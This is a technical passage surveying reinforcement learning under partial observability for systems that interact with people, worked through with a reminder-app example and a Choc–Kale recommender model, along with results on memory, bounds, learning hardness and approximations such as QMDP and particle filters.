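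A model that treats the last reply as the user's condition gives these questions no value, because it assumes the app already has the answer. The app could learn their value by trial and error, but only if the designer adds the user's answer to the recorded state, which the simplified model gives no reason to do. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Fox, 2016) describes the general problem. An agent can't use information it doesn't attend to, and attending to information doesn't help unless the agent also acts on it. What the agent observes and how it acts may therefore each be the best choice given the other, even though changing both together would be better.

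### How good can a memoryless policy be?

If an agent has no memory, acting at random can help. In the two-state example of Singh and colleagues, a random choice earns 0 instead of −8, and this advantage grows without limit as R increases. In the reminder app, sending with some probability after silence makes the app wait for a random number of steps, during which some users recover. Sinha and Mahajan explain that an agent that remembers its whole history loses nothing by using a deterministic policy, so randomness helps only agents that forget. Müller and Montúfar (2021) show in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* that, for each observation, the best memoryless policy has to mix at most as many actions as there are states that could have produced that observation.

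Changing the rule over time can help even more. In the two-state example, alternating between the two actions earns at least 8. Singh and colleagues exclude such policies from their search because the agent would have to remember how much time has passed. Sinha and colleagues argue that repeating a fixed cycle of rules is different from having a longer memory of observations. In one of their examples, an agent at the start of a corridor sees which way to turn at the end. A policy based on a window of recent observations needs a longer window for a longer corridor, but a policy that repeats every three steps works for any length. A longer cycle isn't always better. In another example, where the maximum return is 10, the best policy with a cycle of three earns 7.479 and the best with a cycle of four earns 6.184.

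Without memory, it is also harder to say which policy is best. In an MDP, a single policy is best from every starting state. Singh and colleagues show that a change to a memoryless policy can raise the value of one observation and lower that of another. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example in which the best memoryless policy changes with the probabilities of the starting states. So tuning an app on new users, who are mostly receptive, may produce a different rule from tuning it on long-standing users. Singh and colleagues recommend judging policies by average reward per step, which doesn't depend on the starting state in the problems they consider.

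Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, and a method that improves a policy gradually can get stuck at a local optimum. But memoryless policies often do reasonably well in practice. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, cite a large benchmark in which a method for computing them came within 20% of the optimal value on 60% of the problems. They also doubt that random policies are generally better than deterministic ones, and prefer deterministic ones where predictability and safety matter. The theoretical examples are worst cases, so we can't infer from them how often such failures happen with people.

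These results are also relevant to agents with memory. Fox shows that a designer can treat the agent's memory as a part of the environment that the agent observes and writes to. A policy with limited memory is then a memoryless policy for a larger problem. If a window or counter leaves out something important, the agent has the same difficulties as one that sees only the last reply.

### A bound on the loss from an imperfect summary

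A summary that leaves out very little should cost very little, and there is a theorem to this effect. François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017), in *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, compare the belief given the full history with the belief given only the summary. They add up the absolute differences in probability over all the hidden states, and ε is an upper limit on this sum for every history. If the agent treats the summary as the state and learns from unlimited data, its value loss is at most

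2ε·r_max / (1 − γ)³

where r_max is the largest possible reward in one step.

Suppose that ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1. With two hidden states, as in the reminder app, the summary then gives the probability that the user is receptive to within half a percentage point, which is far more accurate than any realistic model of a person. The bound is

2 × 0.01 × 1 / 0.01³ = 20,000

But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. It would fall below 100 only if ε were less than 0.00005. The bound is this loose because the horizon is long. At γ = 0.5, the same ε gives a bound of 0.16 on returns of up to 2.

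François-Lavet and colleagues call their own bounds loose, and a loose bound is no evidence that the actual loss is large. Sinha and colleagues prove a tighter one. In the case of a policy that doesn't change over time, it is

2/(1 − γ) × (ε_r + γ δ D)

where ε_r is the largest error in predicting the next reward, δ is the largest error in predicting the next value of the summary, and D is the difference between the highest and lowest learned values. If both errors are 0.01 and D is 100, the bound is 200, which is still useless at γ = 0.99. If D is only 1, it is about 4. Prediction errors thus matter much less if a person's state has only a modest effect on future rewards. They cause no loss at all if the best action's advantage is always large enough, as Mladenov and colleagues point out.

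A longer window of past observations usually brings the summary closer to the full history. *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) proves that the loss shrinks exponentially with the window's length under certain conditions, mainly that the initial belief's influence fades over time. That influence fades for the reminder app's belief about fatigue while the app waits, but not for a belief about a fixed trait, such as a user's recovery rate.

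The designer also has to consider how much data there is, because a summary with more possible values allows more policies, and with little data some bad policies will look good by chance. François-Lavet and colleagues tested this on 50 randomly generated POMDPs with five states and two actions each. They compared policies based on the current observation alone with policies that also used one or two earlier observations and actions. With only a few recorded sequences, the shortest history did best, and longer ones became better as the amount of data grew. An app that learns separately for each user has little data per user, so a crude summary may get more reward than an accurate one for a long time.

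### The value of each policy in the reminder app

We learn little about the reminder app from the bounds, but the app is small enough for us to calculate the loss exactly. The table gives the long-run average reward per step, which is the average number of messages answered per step.

| What the app acts on | Rule | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| User's present condition | Send if receptive, wait if fatigued | 0.267 |
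| User's condition one step ago | Send if the user was receptive then | 0.213 |
| Replies and time since the last message | Send again after an answer, wait two steps after silence | 0.197 |
| Own last action | Alternate between sending and waiting | 0.190 |
| Last answer alone, with randomness | Send after an answer, send with probability 0.45 after silence | 0.171 |
| Last answer alone, deterministic | Always send | 0.100 |

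When the app can see the user's present condition, it sends messages only at steps when the user is receptive. Let p be the share of such steps. Messages make the user leave the receptive condition at a rate of 0.5p per step, and waits bring the user back at a rate of 0.25(1 − p). In the long run the two rates are equal, so p = 1/3, and the app earns an average of 0.8 × 1/3 ≈ 0.267 per step.

When the app sees the user's condition one step late, its best rule is to treat the old condition as the current one. A user who was receptive one step ago is still receptive if the app has waited since then, so the first message of a series earns 0.8 on average. An average of two more messages follow, and each has a 0.5 probability of reaching a receptive user, so each earns 0.45 on average. The app then waits an average of five steps before it learns that the user has recovered. In total, it earns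 1.7 in eight steps, or 0.213 per step.

**Replies and a short count.** A user who is receptive at one message has a 0.544 probability of being receptive at the next, compared with 0.394 for a fatigued user. Users are therefore receptive at 46.3% of messages and answer 42.4% of them. Each message takes one step, and each unanswered message adds two more, for an average of 1 + 2 × 0.576 = 2.15 steps per message. The average reward per step is 0.424/2.15 = 0.197. Tracking an exact belief and choosing the best action for it would raise this average by less than 0.001.

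Suppose the app alternates between sending a message and waiting. A user who is receptive at one message has a 0.625 probability of being receptive at the next, after possible fatigue and one wait. For a user who is fatigued at one message, the probability is 0.25. Users are therefore receptive at 40% of messages and answer 38% of all messages. Since the app sends at half of all steps, it earns an average of 0.190 per step.

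An app that uses only the last answer, but can randomize its choice, waits 1.22 steps on average after a silence. Users are receptive for 30.6% of its messages and answer 31.5%. Each message takes up 1.84 steps on average, including the waits that follow it, so the app gets 0.171 answers per step. Other probabilities do no better to three decimal places.

Four deterministic rules are possible when the agent uses only the last answer. A rule that waits after silence permanently stops sending at the first silence, and one that waits after an answer permanently stops at the first answer. A rule that waits in both cases never sends. The remaining rule sends every time, which keeps the user fatigued and earns 0.100. Q-learning also finds this rule.

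The last result depends on how the designer defines the observation. Suppose the app recorded only whether an answer arrived in the previous step, so that waiting looked the same as sending a message and getting no answer. The best deterministic rule would then be to wait after an answer and send otherwise, which earns 0.124. This rule gives users a rest just after they answer and keeps messaging those who don't.

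For this app, a little memory recovers most of what inference can give. If the app records whether it sent a message at the previous step, its average reward rises from 0.100 to 0.190. Exact inference from all past replies and actions would add only about 0.007 to this. Observing the user's condition directly raises the average reward to 0.267, 35% above the best that inference can do. Even observing the condition one step late is better than inference. A designer with these users should therefore look for a way to measure fatigue before trying to infer it better, provided that the measurement doesn't itself tire people.

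### What would change this result

Inference adds little here because the app learns about the user's condition before the message, and the message then tires half of the receptive users. More informative replies would only partly solve this. The next table compares the original app with two variants. In the first, receptive users always answer and fatigued users never do. In the second, the answer rates are unchanged, but the probability that a message tires a receptive user and the probability that a fatigued user recovers during a wait are both 0.05.

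| Users | Simple fixed schedule | Simple rule based on replies | Condition seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.190 | 0.197 | 0.267 |
| Replies reveal the condition exactly | 0.203 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Condition changes slowly | 0.229 | 0.308 | 0.400 |

The schedule sends at every third step in the first variant and at every second step in the other two rows. When replies reveal the condition exactly, the rule based on them is the original one. When the condition changes slowly, the rule keeps sending until the user ignores two messages in a row and then waits five steps. Replies are worth much more in that case because what they reveal about the user stays true for longer. The rule based on replies earns about a third more than the schedule, although seeing the condition is still better.

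Replies are also more valuable when users differ. In the earlier example, some users recover with probability 0.45 per step of waiting and others with probability 0.05. Alternation earns 0.267 with the fast recoverers but only 0.083 with the slow ones, less than the 0.100 from sending constantly. The app needs a different rule for each kind of user, and it can tell which kind a user is only from their replies.

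For some parameters, even an app that saw the user's condition would do best by sending constantly. Let u be the answer rate of receptive users, v that of fatigued users, f the probability that a message tires a receptive user and c the probability of recovery during a wait. In the long run, sending only to receptive users averages u·c/(c + f) answers per step, while sending constantly averages v. In the original app, constant sending becomes the best policy if v is above 27% or c is below about 0.07. The app then loses no reward by treating the last answer as the state, but the user never gets a rest. The reward counts only answered messages, so fatigue affects it in this model only by lowering the answer rate.

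## Why are slow changes in a person hard to learn from?

In the variant of the reminder app whose users changed slowly, replies were more valuable because the information in them stayed accurate for longer. That calculation assumed that the app knew the correct probabilities of fatigue and recovery. Slow change is a disadvantage for a system that has to learn from data how its actions change people, because each action has a tiny effect that builds up over weeks or months and is hard to separate from everything else that happens to the user in that time.

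### Evidence that users change over months

Companies usually evaluate a change to a website with an A/B test, in which one random group of users gets the old version (A) and another gets the new one (B). If B also changes the users, the test mixes that change with B's immediate effect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways to separate these effects for the ads on Google's search page. In the first, both groups get the same version again after the test, so any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they saw during it. In the second, one group gets B throughout, and each day a new random group of users who otherwise see A also gets B. Both groups see B that day, so a difference between them shows how much the longer exposure has changed the first group.

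The Google team followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. Users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, following roughly exponential curves with the same rate. Hohnhold and O'Brien report in *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) that the quality of the ads users had previously seen or clicked drove this change. Long-term effects were often much smaller than immediate ones, so a seasonal shift could hide them. On phones, however, they were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business.

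These experiments tracked browser cookies rather than people, and long-lived cookies could be unrepresentative. The Google team thinks this is unlikely to explain the results, because ad quality reliably predicted the effects and has no obvious connection with cookie bias. The team also built a model to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements, but had little data for it because each data point was a study that usually lasted about three months.

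Video recommendations provide similar evidence. Wilhelm, Ramanathan and Gillenwater (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, re-ranked videos on YouTube's homepage so that users saw fewer near-duplicates. Engagement on live traffic rose substantially in both the short and long term. Mladenov and colleagues cite this study and Google's ad experiments as evidence that users' hidden states change slowly.

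An effect can also grow or shrink during a test. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) attributes some of these changes to users learning about the product, as when a feature attracts people only while it is new. How long an influence lasts therefore has to be measured in each system.

### A model of satisfaction

Mladenov and colleagues built a deliberately simple model of a recommender system with two kinds of item. "Choc" items are immediately appealing but lower the user's satisfaction with the system over time. "Kale" items are less appealing but raise it. The model keeps a running total p of past exposure, in which older recommendations gradually lose weight:

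p′ = βp + 1 after Kale, and p′ = βp − 1 after Choc

Satisfaction s is an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of this total, between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−τp))

The constant β sets how slowly past exposure fades, and τ sets how strongly exposure affects satisfaction. The reward is the user's engagement, which varies randomly around an average of 8s for Choc and 2s for Kale in the simulations. The recommender observes engagement but not the satisfaction that influences it, so the problem is a POMDP.

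With β = 0.9 and τ = 0.25, the values used in the simulations, recommending Choc every time lowers satisfaction to 0.08 and earns 0.61 per step in the long run. Recommending Kale every time raises satisfaction to 0.92 and earns 1.85. A repeating cycle of one Choc and two Kale earns 2.86, more than either. A good policy recommends Kale to build up satisfaction when it is low, and Choc to use some of it when it is high.

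A designer who knew β and τ could add satisfaction in this model to the observed state, as with the dose variable in the reminder app. For real users, nobody knows these constants in advance or has a reliable list of which items are Choc, and satisfaction has many other causes.

### Why a single recommendation is hard to evaluate

Suppose satisfaction is 0.7, γ is 0.99 and every later item is a blend of one-third Choc and two-thirds Kale. Recommending Choc instead of Kale earns 4.2 more now but about 3.9 less later, an advantage of only about 0.3 in a total return of about 280. If satisfaction is 0.6, Choc earns 3.6 more now but about 4.2 less later, so Kale is better by about 0.6. An error of 0.1 in the estimated satisfaction can therefore reverse the choice.

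If errors in the state can make each estimated action value wrong by up to δ, the agent can be sure of identifying the best action only when that action's true value exceeds every other action's by more than 2δ. When the gap is smaller, the agent may choose the wrong action, and it can repeat the mistake whenever it returns to such a state. Mladenov and colleagues ran Q-learning ten times on the Choc–Kale model with noise added to the satisfaction level. The learned values of the two actions were essentially indistinguishable except at the highest satisfaction levels, and the resulting policies were extremely poor.

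Real recommender systems also have much longer horizons. Mladenov and colleagues estimate that recommendations can affect a user's hidden state over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.004% of its value, so the agent ignores almost all of this influence. At γ = 0.9999, it counts for 90%. But with γ that close to 1, errors in the state affect the estimated values over a much longer period, and the earlier bound on the loss from an imperfect summary becomes very large.

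### Holding an action for several steps

The remedy that Mladenov and colleagues propose is to make the agent choose less often. It picks an action and repeats it for k steps, then chooses again. For a recommender system, this means staying with one kind of item rather than showing the same video five times. The agent then compares five Choc items with five Kale items, and the difference between these is easier to detect than the difference between single items. If the better action has an advantage A at every one of the k steps, holding it has an advantage of

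A × (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

which is about 4.9A for k = 5 and γ = 0.99. Mladenov and colleagues call this advantage amplification.

Holding an action also has a cost, because the agent can't switch when the user's state changes. The cost depends on L, the largest amount by which an action's optimal value can change in one step. Suppose the agent picks the best action at the start of a period. Over k steps, that action's value can fall by at most kL and another action's value can rise by at most kL, so the agent loses at most 2kL at each step compared with choosing freely. Added up over all future steps with discounting, the total loss is at most

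2kL / (1 − γ)

If the person changes very slowly, L is close to zero and the agent loses almost nothing by holding an action.

In the Choc–Kale simulations, however, the bound is too loose to be useful. One Choc item can change action values by about 3, so the bound is 3,000 for k = 5 and γ = 0.99, while no return can exceed 800. The actual loss from holding is much smaller. For example, stretching the cycle from one Choc and two Kale to five Choc and ten Kale lowers the average reward by about 3%, from 2.86 to 2.76.

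To test the method, Mladenov and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the satisfaction level and trained ten policies for each setting. At γ = 0.99, agents that held each action for three or five steps earned higher returns than an agent that chose an action at every step, almost twice as high in the best case. Returns improved similarly in a second simulation, in which the agent nudged users towards more or less Kale-like items.

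Mladenov and colleagues also tried a more flexible method that subtracts an artificial penalty from the reward whenever the agent changes its action. The agent then repeats an action until the benefit of switching outweighs the penalty, but it can still react at once to a rare, important event. The gains were smaller, and when the penalty was too large, the policy did worse than one without it. They suggest that holding actions did better partly because it also changed how the agent collected its training data. An agent that tries Kale five times in a row sees what happens to a more satisfied user, which it would rarely see if it chose each action at random.

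The simulation is much easier than the problem that motivated it. Past exposure loses 10% of its weight at every step, so a recommendation's effect largely disappears within a few dozen steps rather than 10,000. The experimenters also added the noise themselves, rather than getting it from an attempt to infer satisfaction from engagement. The results show that errors in the state can ruin learning and that holding actions can help, but they don't measure how much a real service would gain.

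### What recommender research has done since 2019

Much of the later work simplifies the problem before learning starts, for example by planning over a single visit. *RecoMind* (2025) starts from an existing model of immediate responses and trains an agent to improve satisfaction within a session, as a step towards longer-term planning. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also optimizes the return per session. Its agent did better than conventionally trained recommenders on every measure of estimated return, but the estimates came from logged data, partly through a model of user responses. Logs from an old policy can miss slow changes that a new policy would cause, and a per-session return leaves out any effects on the user that last into the next visit.

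Another approach replaces the distant goal with an earlier signal. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) notes that data on whether users come back are sparse and delayed, and that any one recommendation is only partly responsible for their return. Only about 4% of its low-engagement users moved to sustained higher engagement, so the paper looks for single-day behaviour that precedes such a change. Several shallow signals switched between positive and negative once the analysis accounted for how many items users had been shown, but saving items remained a positive sign. A designer who picks the wrong early signal could train the agent to do the opposite of what they intended.

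*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) tested an early signal of this kind on Pinterest, where users save images and links as "Pins". The recommender took into account whether users were likely to return to the Pins they saved. In a two-month experiment with about 12 million users per group, clicks on revisited Pins rose by 0.95% to 1.42%, and the increase was larger over seven days than on the same day. This is good evidence that a recommender can affect what people do days later, but weaker evidence of a change in the people themselves, because the two groups were still getting different recommendations when the reported clicks were counted.

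A designer can also assume that long-term effects arise in one particular way. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes how engineers at Spotify started with a general reinforcement learning model and simplified it by assuming that recommendations matter in the long run mainly by creating habits of listening to individual pieces of content. One model predicts whether the user will try an item, and another predicts how strong the habit will become. This assumption makes learning much easier, but it leaves out other long-term effects, such as the user tiring of the whole service.

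Other systems keep the MDP and use the user's recorded history as the state. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) represents the user by the items they have interacted with. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) adds a higher-level policy that restricts the categories, and a lower-level policy uses past recommendations and responses to pick items within them. A long history can contain the information needed to estimate satisfaction, but it doesn't make the effect of one recommendation larger, so the difficulty Mladenov and colleagues identified remains.

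Some live systems do use explicit beliefs, though over shorter periods. In *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024), YouTube's recommender keeps a belief about what the user currently wants and updates it while filling the positions on a page. Daily active users increased in live experiments. The hidden state here is the intent behind a visit, which is easier to infer than satisfaction built up over months.

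### When can a designer treat the person as fixed?

If a person hardly changes from one step to the next, ignoring the change seems reasonable. *Adaptive User Journeys in Pharma E-Commerce with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends bandits for problems where long-term changes in the state matter little. A bandit is an agent that learns which action gives the highest immediate reward, without planning for the action's effect on later states. It needs far less data than an agent that plans ahead, and it is often the right choice for a short task.

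In the Choc–Kale model, an agent that knows the user's satisfaction but treats it as fixed recommends Choc at every step, since 8s is always more than 2s. The table compares this agent's total reward with the total from a repeating cycle of one Choc and two Kale, both starting from a satisfaction of 0.7.

| Number of steps | Satisfaction treated as fixed (always Choc) | One Choc, then two Kale |
|---|---|---|
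| 10 | 34 | 31 |
| 100 | 97 | 287 |
| 1,000 | 644 | 2,858 |

The simpler agent is ahead for the first twelve steps. If satisfaction changed a thousand times more slowly, it would stay ahead for more than 10,000 steps and would win an A/B test that ended before then. Slow change therefore justifies modelling the person's state as fixed only if the interaction also ends early or the agent's small effects don't add up.

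*Faster Reinforcement Learning by Freezing Slow States* (2023) offers a compromise in which the agent treats the slow part of the state as fixed for T steps while it plans its immediate actions, and a higher-level plan accounts for how that part changes from one T-step period to the next. The paper divides the resulting loss into three parts: error in the rewards from using an outdated slow state, error from ignoring what follows the T steps, and error in the higher-level plan. An agent that influences people needs the higher-level plan, because without it the agent would plan each period as if its effects on the person did not carry over to the next.

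Some models leave out the agent's influence but still treat the person's state as hidden. *Latent Bandits Revisited* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each user has one of a few hidden types, which stays the same for a session. The system learns offline how each type responds, then only has to find out which type the user is. The reward it loses grows with the square root of the number of types rather than of the number of items. With 10 types and 1,000 items, that is a tenfold reduction, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the offline model is wrong, the bound on the loss also contains a term that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

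In Hong and colleagues' model of drifting tastes, the agent draws a type at random from its belief about the user and picks the best item for that type, so it keeps trying alternatives while it is uncertain. *Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments* (2021) also lets users change type, but limits the total number of changes. In both models, recommendations don't affect these changes, so the agent gains nothing by giving up engagement now to improve the user's state later.

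*Optimal Recommendation to Users that React* (Meshram, Gopalan and Manjunath, 2016) uses a POMDP in which users' hidden preferences depend on past recommendations. The agent learns how strong this dependence is from users' yes-or-no responses. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user whose interest declines with extended consumption, so an interruption now can increase engagement later.

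The difference matters even if the agent can track the person perfectly. An agent that uses a random-drift model of the Choc–Kale user could follow every fall in satisfaction and would still recommend Choc each time, because the model treats the decline as independent of the recommendations.

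## What does a partially observable model cost, and which approximations are used?

A POMDP for the reminder app is easy to specify and solve, because the belief is a single number, four probabilities describe the user, and a short calculation finds the best rule. Both tasks quickly become harder as the model of the person becomes more detailed. With five levels each of trust, fatigue and skill, there are 125 hidden states, and the agent has to keep a probability for each. Finding a good policy can then be too hard even if the model is correct. The designer also has to obtain the model, and data on people's behaviour may not be enough to determine it.

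### Planning with a known model

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier work showing that computing the best policy for a POMDP with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if the agent knows every probability in the model. The problem is therefore at least as hard as any NP problem, and computer scientists expect solving it to take exponential time in the worst case.

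The number of possible histories gives an idea of why. Each step of the reminder app has three possible outcomes: the app waits, the user answers or the user stays silent. That makes 59,049 possible histories after 10 steps and about 206 trillion after 30. A planner that works with beliefs doesn't have to examine every history separately, but van Zuijlen and Antunes note that the complexity of the best value function still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

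If the agent acts forever, whether some policy achieves a given return is undecidable in general, as Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999. Discounting makes this less serious because distant rewards hardly count. If each reward is at most 1 and γ = 0.9, everything after the first 100 steps adds at most 0.0003 to the return, so the agent can ignore it and solve a 100-step problem instead, though even that may take far too long.

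These results describe the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues cite a planning algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially if the observations carry enough information about the state. Mixed observability also makes planning easier, because the belief then covers only the hidden part of the state.

### Learning when observations say little

Learning the model can also take a very large number of attempts, as Liu and colleagues illustrate with a combination lock. The agent starts in a good state and stays there only if it takes one particular action at each step. A single wrong action moves it permanently to a bad state. The two states look identical until the last step, when the good one gives a reward of 1. The agent therefore has to try whole sequences of actions until one works. With two actions and 30 daily decisions, there are about a billion sequences, and each attempt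 would require a new user and take a month.

People are unlikely to resemble combination locks, because they usually show some sign of their condition along the way. Liu and colleagues prove that learning is feasible in POMDPs with such signs, which they call weakly revealing. If everyone in one group of users is receptive and everyone in another is fatigued, the condition requires some observations to be more common in one group than in the other. With more than two hidden states, this has to hold for any two groups that have no state in common, however the states are mixed within each group.

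A number α measures how well the observations separate the states in the worst case. It is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the matrix of observation probabilities. When the reminder app sends a message, the answer rates of 0.8 and 0.1 give α = 0.69. Rates of 0.5 and 0.4 would give α = 0.10, and equal rates would give zero. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues needs an amount of data that grows only polynomially with 1/α and with the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps.

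A single observation is often not enough, however. An app that sees only whether the user answered can separate at most two states with one observation, so it needs several to separate 125. Liu and colleagues extend the condition to the next m observations, under suitable actions, but the data requirement can then grow exponentially with m. They prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that even these easier POMDPs can need data that grows at least as fast as the number of hidden states to the power 1.5, while an MDP needs data roughly in proportion to the number of states. With 100 states, that is a tenfold difference, ignoring constants.

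Lasting differences between users are a special case. If each user follows one of several MDPs and the agent doesn't know which, the problem is called a latent MDP. Liu and colleagues report that learning these is also hard in the worst case, but is easier if the agent finds out each user's type at the end. An app could try to learn the type through an exit interview.

Extra measurements can also help. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight*, let the learner collect several observations of each hidden state after an episode. Learning can then be sample-efficient as long as every state has its own pattern of observations, even if a mixture of other states would produce the same pattern on average. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) shows that the data requirement also stays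 polynomial when the learner can take an action that measures the state. Both results are harder to use with people, because someone asked the same question five times in an evening may repeat the first answer, and no instrument measures trust directly.

### Several models can fit the same behaviour

The agent needs a correct model to compute a belief. Physics supplies much of the model for a robot, but a designer modelling a person has to rely on a psychological theory, an expert's judgement or a model fitted to past behaviour. Very different models can fit that behaviour equally well.

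Suppose the reminder app has always alternated between sending a message and waiting, and its users answer 38% of messages. One designer explains the replies with the fatigue model used so far. Another thinks that users are either engaged or inattentive, and that messages re-engage inattentive users while engaged users become inattentive without them. In both models, users answer with probability 0.8 in the better condition and 0.1 in the worse one.

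| | Fatigue model | Engagement model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a message | Tires a receptive user with probability 0.5 | Wins back an inattentive user with probability 0.4 |
| Effect of a wait | A fatigued user recovers with probability 0.25 | An engaged user drifts away with probability 0.375 |
| Answers on the alternating schedule | 38% | 38% |
| Answers to an extra message sent straight after another | 24% | 55% |
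| Average reward for sending at every step | 0.100 | 0.800 |

In both models, a user in the better condition at one message has a 0.625 probability of still being in it at the next, and a user in the worse condition has a 0.25 probability of having moved to the better one. The models therefore assign the same probability to every sequence of replies on this schedule. No amount of additional data from this schedule would help the designer choose between them, and neither would testing how well each model predicts held-out data.

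If the engagement model is right, the app should send at every step. If the designer believes this model but the fatigue model is right, the app earns 0.100 per step, compared with the 0.190 it would have earned by continuing to alternate, which requires no model of the person. A wrong hidden-state model can therefore do worse than no model, even if it fits all the available data perfectly.

To settle the question, the app could send two messages in a row to some randomly chosen users and measure whether they answer the second one 24% or 55% of the time. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues would automatically run a more drastic version of this experiment. It keeps every model that explains the data almost as well as the best one, then follows the policy of whichever model predicts the most reward. Here it would start sending messages constantly, then reject the engagement model when the answer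 rate collapsed. This is an efficient way to learn, but it burdens users with too many messages.

### Acting as if the state will soon be known

If the designer has a model but can't solve the POMDP, a simple approximation is QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced in 1995. The agent first solves the problem as an MDP, as if it could see the state. This gives the value Q(s, a) of each action in each state. The agent then averages these values over its belief and picks the action with the highest average:

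Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

This value would be correct if the agent were uncertain about the state now but could see it from the next step on. The method takes little more computation than solving an MDP, and it still uses the whole belief.

In the reminder app, with the long-run average as the goal, sending instead of waiting is worth 0.267 more if the user is receptive and 0.167 less if the user is fatigued, counting later effects. QMDP therefore sends when

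0.267b > 0.167(1 − b)

which means that the probability b of a receptive user must be above 0.385. After an answer, b is always at least 0.43, so the app sends again. After silence, it takes two waits to get above the threshold. This is exactly the rule that earned 0.197 in the earlier comparison, almost the best possible.

QMDP is a poor choice for an agent that should sometimes act just to gain information. Suppose the app can again ask users how they are, but each question now reduces its reward by 0.01. QMDP values actions as if the app could see the user's condition. Asking would then have the same effect as waiting, with 0.01 less reward, so an app using QMDP never asks. It still earns 0.197 per step, compared with 0.232 for the earlier policy of asking until the user is receptive and then sending two reminders. QMDP is better suited to agents that learn enough from their ordinary actions.

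### What a summary has to keep

An agent can also do without a belief and act on another agent state. As explained earlier, this loses nothing if the agent state predicts the next reward and its own next value as well as the whole history does. Sinha and Mahajan write these two conditions as

E[r | h, a] = E[r | z, a] and P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | z, a)

where h is the history, z the agent state, z′ its next value, a the action and r the reward. The second condition holds automatically if z predicts the next observation as well as the history does, which is often easier to check because the agent eventually sees that observation.

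The conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) uses a corridor like the one in the earlier example, where a coloured sign at the start shows which way to turn at the end. An agent that remembers the colour but not how far it has walked can't predict when the reward will come, but it still turns the right way every time.

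#### Windows

The most common summary is a window of the last few observations and actions, called frame stacking. A window of recent actions is exact if the only problem is a known, constant delay. Otherwise, the agent loses any information from before the window. The standard agents for Atari video games see four recent frames at once because a single frame doesn't show which way an object is moving. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that researchers usually describe these games as MDPs although they are POMDPs, and that changing the number of frames can greatly change the results. A designer can therefore approximate a POMDP without noticing.

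Longer windows are harder to learn from because the number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses how much data an agent needs to estimate an MDP whose states are windows. The method uses a single long record, which for an app could be one user's history. Like the earlier result on window length, the analysis assumes that the influence of old beliefs fades, so it does not cover lasting traits.

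#### Learned memory

A recurrent neural network keeps a fixed number of memory values and updates them at each step, so it could in principle retain something from the first day of use. It learns from experience what to keep and needs no model of the person. But Nangue Tasse and colleagues explain that training largely cancels the efficiency gained from a fixed-size memory. Each time the network's parameters change, the old memory values become outdated, and the network has to process the stored observations again. A transformer processes a window of past observations directly, as a chatbot does with a conversation. The computation needed to choose an action grows with the square of the window's length.

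Sinha and Mahajan describe a way to make a recurrent memory more like a sufficient summary. Training also penalizes the network for errors in predicting the next reward and either its own next state or the next observation. In simulated grid worlds, this greatly improved performance on the larger and more complicated tasks.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues' agent keeps a few past observations and learns which one to discard when a new one arrives. In a corridor of length 16, a conventional window needs 16 observations to retain the sign, while their agent needs 2. By their scaling, a transformer would need about 1/64 as much computation to choose an action. After training at this length, their agent also solved a million-step corridor every time, but agents with the 16-observation window failed.

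This test strongly favours selective memory, because one observation contains everything worth remembering and the experimenters told the agent how many slots it would need. Signs of fatigue or falling trust are usually weak and spread over many replies, so storing two of them would not be enough. The guarantee for methods such as Q-learning also assumes that all histories with the same stored observations have the same value. This assumption would fail if two users had sent the same last replies but one had received forty more messages.

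### Particle beliefs

If the designer has a model but there are too many hidden states to compute an exact belief, the agent can use a particle filter. The filter keeps, say, 100 guesses about the hidden state, called particles, each with a weight. At every step, it samples each particle's next state from the transition function and raises the weights of particles that would have made the new observation likely. From time to time, it replaces unlikely particles with copies of likely ones. A particle filter is somewhat less accurate than an exact belief, and all the particles can miss the true state if that state is rare. It also depends on the model as much as an exact belief does.

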